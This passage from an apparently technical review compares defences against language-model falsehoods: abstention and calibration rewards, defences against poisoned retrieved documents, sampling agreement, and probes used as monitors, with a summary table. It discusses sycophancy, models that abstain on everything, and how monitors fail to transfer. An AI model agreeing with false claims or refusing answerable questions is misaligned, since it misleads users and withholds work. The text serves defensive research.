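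Perturbing activations may help less with facts than with harmful requests. The right response to a harmful request is usually a refusal, which the model already knows how to write. Perturbation may stabilise a response the model already knows, but it can't teach the model a fact it never learned. It might help a model that knows *Pride and Prejudice* appeared in 1813 keep to that date when a user insists on 1831 or a document gives that year.

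### Rewarding abstention

Abstention rewards address falsehoods that come from guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for every test question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score for answering of

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

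This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, the stated threshold. The penalty is 9 points for a threshold of 0.9 and 3 points for 0.75. (Kalai and colleagues mistakenly print 2 for the latter.) A model that is 80% sure should answer when the threshold is 0.75, for an expected gain of 0.2 points. At 0.9 it should abstain, because answering would lose 1 point on average.

Kalai and colleagues want the best-known benchmarks to adopt this scoring. Nine of the ten they reviewed graded answers only as right or wrong. They argue that stating the threshold matters because one model could then do best at every threshold, whereas developers facing a hidden penalty have to guess how cautious the model should be.

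Using the same rule as a training reward requires questions with checkable answers, but nobody has to write false statements. Training uses the model's own errors, so there is no gap between synthetic and on-policy errors.

### One model for many thresholds

An earlier attempt to train a model with varying thresholds failed, because the model behaved the same whatever threshold the prompt gave. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure largely to a routine step in the training algorithm. The algorithm samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the division erases the threshold:

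| Threshold | Reward for right and wrong answers | After subtracting the average | After also dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| 0.9 | 1 and −9 | 5 and −5 | 1 and −1 |

The same thing happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. Groups with right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some information about the threshold, but they were rare. Che and colleagues found that when a model seldom answers, the division makes it learn as if every penalty were 1 point, which moves the break-even confidence to one half.

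He and colleagues left out the division. The largest penalties could then have dominated training, so the researchers gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds. By the end, a right answer earned 1 − *t* and a wrong one lost *t*, which leaves the break-even point unchanged.

With these changes, the threshold did give a real degree of control over a 4-billion-parameter model. When He and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.9, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the requested 90%.

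The method works much better for mathematics than for obscure facts. On a mathematics contest, the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model never fell below the threshold. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, it fell short by an average of 0.368. The ten thresholds in the test average 0.45, so a model that was always wrong would have fallen short by 0.45. This implies that only about 9% of the model's answers were right when it could decline to answer, compared with 8.3% when it had to answer every question. Training made the model answer obscure questions less often, but its selection of which answers to withhold was barely better than random.

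Adversarial training would not obviously do better here, since it can't supply the missing facts either.

### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

The alternative that Che and colleagues recommend is for the model to state its confidence *c* in every answer, with the threshold applied only afterwards. The reward for this follows from threshold scoring, as *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows. Let *y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the scaled rewards, an answer earns *y* − *t* at each threshold below *c* and nothing at higher thresholds. Adding these up over all thresholds and doubling the total gives

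$$2\int_0^c (y-t)\,dt = 2yc-c^2 = y-(y-c)^2$$

The last step uses *y*² = *y*. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second is the Brier score, a standard penalty for misjudged confidence. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. For any given answer, the average score is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's true chance of being right.

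He et al. tested their method against this kind of training on the same questions. With 30-billion-parameter models, their method had a smaller average shortfall (0.001 versus 0.025) and a better overall score (0.261 versus 0.236). With 4-billion-parameter models, its shortfall was again smaller but its overall score was worse (0.214 versus 0.235), so neither method is clearly better for small models. Both methods had little effect on accuracy when the models had to answer every question.

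Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a similar reward on the mixture of questions that had made their abstaining model collapse. The new model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%.

Fixed rewards for abstaining have less predictable effects. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" reduced Qwen-3-4B's share of wrong answers on multiple-choice medical questions from 32.5% to 10.3%, with the model abstaining 41.0% of the time. The same reward made Granite-3.3-2B abstain on every question. On open-ended questions, this kind of training didn't reduce hallucinations, because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

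*KARL* (2026) reports the opposite failure, in which rewards of 1, 0 and −1 made the model abstain so often early in training that it never recovered. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward to each question. If the model's estimated chance of being right is *p*, the reward for abstaining is 1 − *p*, before a further correction for refusing too much or too little. Answering then has the higher expected reward when *p* is above one half.

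### Checking answers against documents

Checks made while the model is in use leave its weights unchanged. RAGForensics, one of the defences in Tan and colleagues' comparison, prompts a language model to judge the retrieved documents over several rounds and filter out suspicious ones. With Vicuna, it reduced the attacker's success rate from 45% to 3% and lowered accuracy without an attack by 7 points. With Mistral, the success rate fell from 46% to 7%, but accuracy without an attack fell by 20 points. Accuracy probably fell because the filter discarded useful documents, a false alarm much like those of an overtrained detector.

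Retrieval can keep answers current more easily than adversarial training can. When a central bank changes its interest rate, a new document can correct the answer immediately, whereas an adversarially trained model may need retraining.

But finding the right document doesn't ensure that the model will use it, as Sharma and colleagues showed with reworded questions. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing. Searching also doesn't help with mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word.

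Developers can also move the check into training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a short answer 1 point if it is correct or expresses uncertainty, and 0 if it is wrong. After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Answering never scores better than abstaining, so the reward alone doesn't keep the model from abstaining on everything. The developers argue that the model keeps its confident answers because doing so changes its behaviour the least.

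### Agreement among repeated answers

A system can also ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. Pesaranghader and Li describe a measure called semantic entropy, which first groups answers that mean the same thing:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*. If four answers out of five say that a bank's profit rose and one says that it fell, *H* is about 0.50. If all five agree, it is 0. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

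Two small trials from 2025 illustrate when checking repeated answers for agreement can catch a false statement, although Kalai and colleagues ran them for another purpose. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. The entropy is 1.10, the highest possible for three answers, so the check would have caught the guess. They also asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". Every answer was 2 or 3, and the right answer is 1. Choosing the most common answer would have been wrong however the ten were split, and a model that always said 2 would have had an entropy of 0, so the check would have missed the error.

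Sampling agreement detects guesses but misses firmly learned misconceptions. Adversarial training can in principle cover these misconceptions if the training data includes them with the right answers. Sampling needs no labelled falsehoods, but it is slow for long texts because the system must check each claim separately. Five samples for each of 60 claims would take 300 extra generations.

### Probes as monitors

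A probe takes little extra computation to run, because it uses activations that the model computes anyway. But it needs labelled falsehoods for training, and it can learn the same kinds of shortcut as any other detector. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the model agreed with a user who was right. Without these examples, a probe could score well just by recognising agreement.

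Prasad and colleagues' *Features as Rewards* provides the most informative comparison between training and monitoring. Adding probes and corrections to the untrained model reduced hallucinations about three times as much as training alone did. That favours monitoring, at least for one model and one kind of question. But other probes have performed close to chance on new datasets, so a developer would need to test a monitor on the kind of text it will check.

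Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into readable text, and Anthropic already uses them as a basis for production monitors. However, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### The defences side by side

| Defence | Falsehoods it covers | What it needs | What it guarantees | Cost at use | How it fails |
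|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Those similar to its training examples | Labelled falsehoods, right responses and matching true statements | Nothing | None, or one call to a separate detector | Misses unfamiliar errors and rejects true statements |
| Voting on separate answers | A few false documents | Several independent documents and answers that a program can compare | The winning answer stays the same if few enough documents are false | One model call per group of documents | Returns errors that most documents share |
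| PRA-RAG | A few false documents | Mostly clean groups of documents | A limit on how far an embedding moves | Comparing groups, then one answer | May miss subtle changes and lowers accuracy with some models |
| Latent adversarial training | Little evidence for falsehoods, more for harmful requests | Access to the weights, and a right and a wrong response to each prompt | Nothing about real text | None | Can't supply missing facts |
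| Abstention rewards | The model's own guesses | Questions with checkable answers | Nothing in practice, though the ideal behaviour is known | Fewer answers | Refuses too often, or withholds the wrong answers |
| Retrieval with verification | Claims that documents can settle | A reliable collection and a checker | Nothing | A search and extra model calls | Finds nothing, trusts a false document or discards a good one |
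| Sampling agreement | Guesses that vary between attempts | Repeated answers to the same question | Nothing | Several generations per claim | Misses errors that the model repeats consistently |
| Probes | Errors that leave a recognisable trace in the activations | Access to activations and labelled errors | Nothing | Very little | Transfers poorly to new kinds of text |
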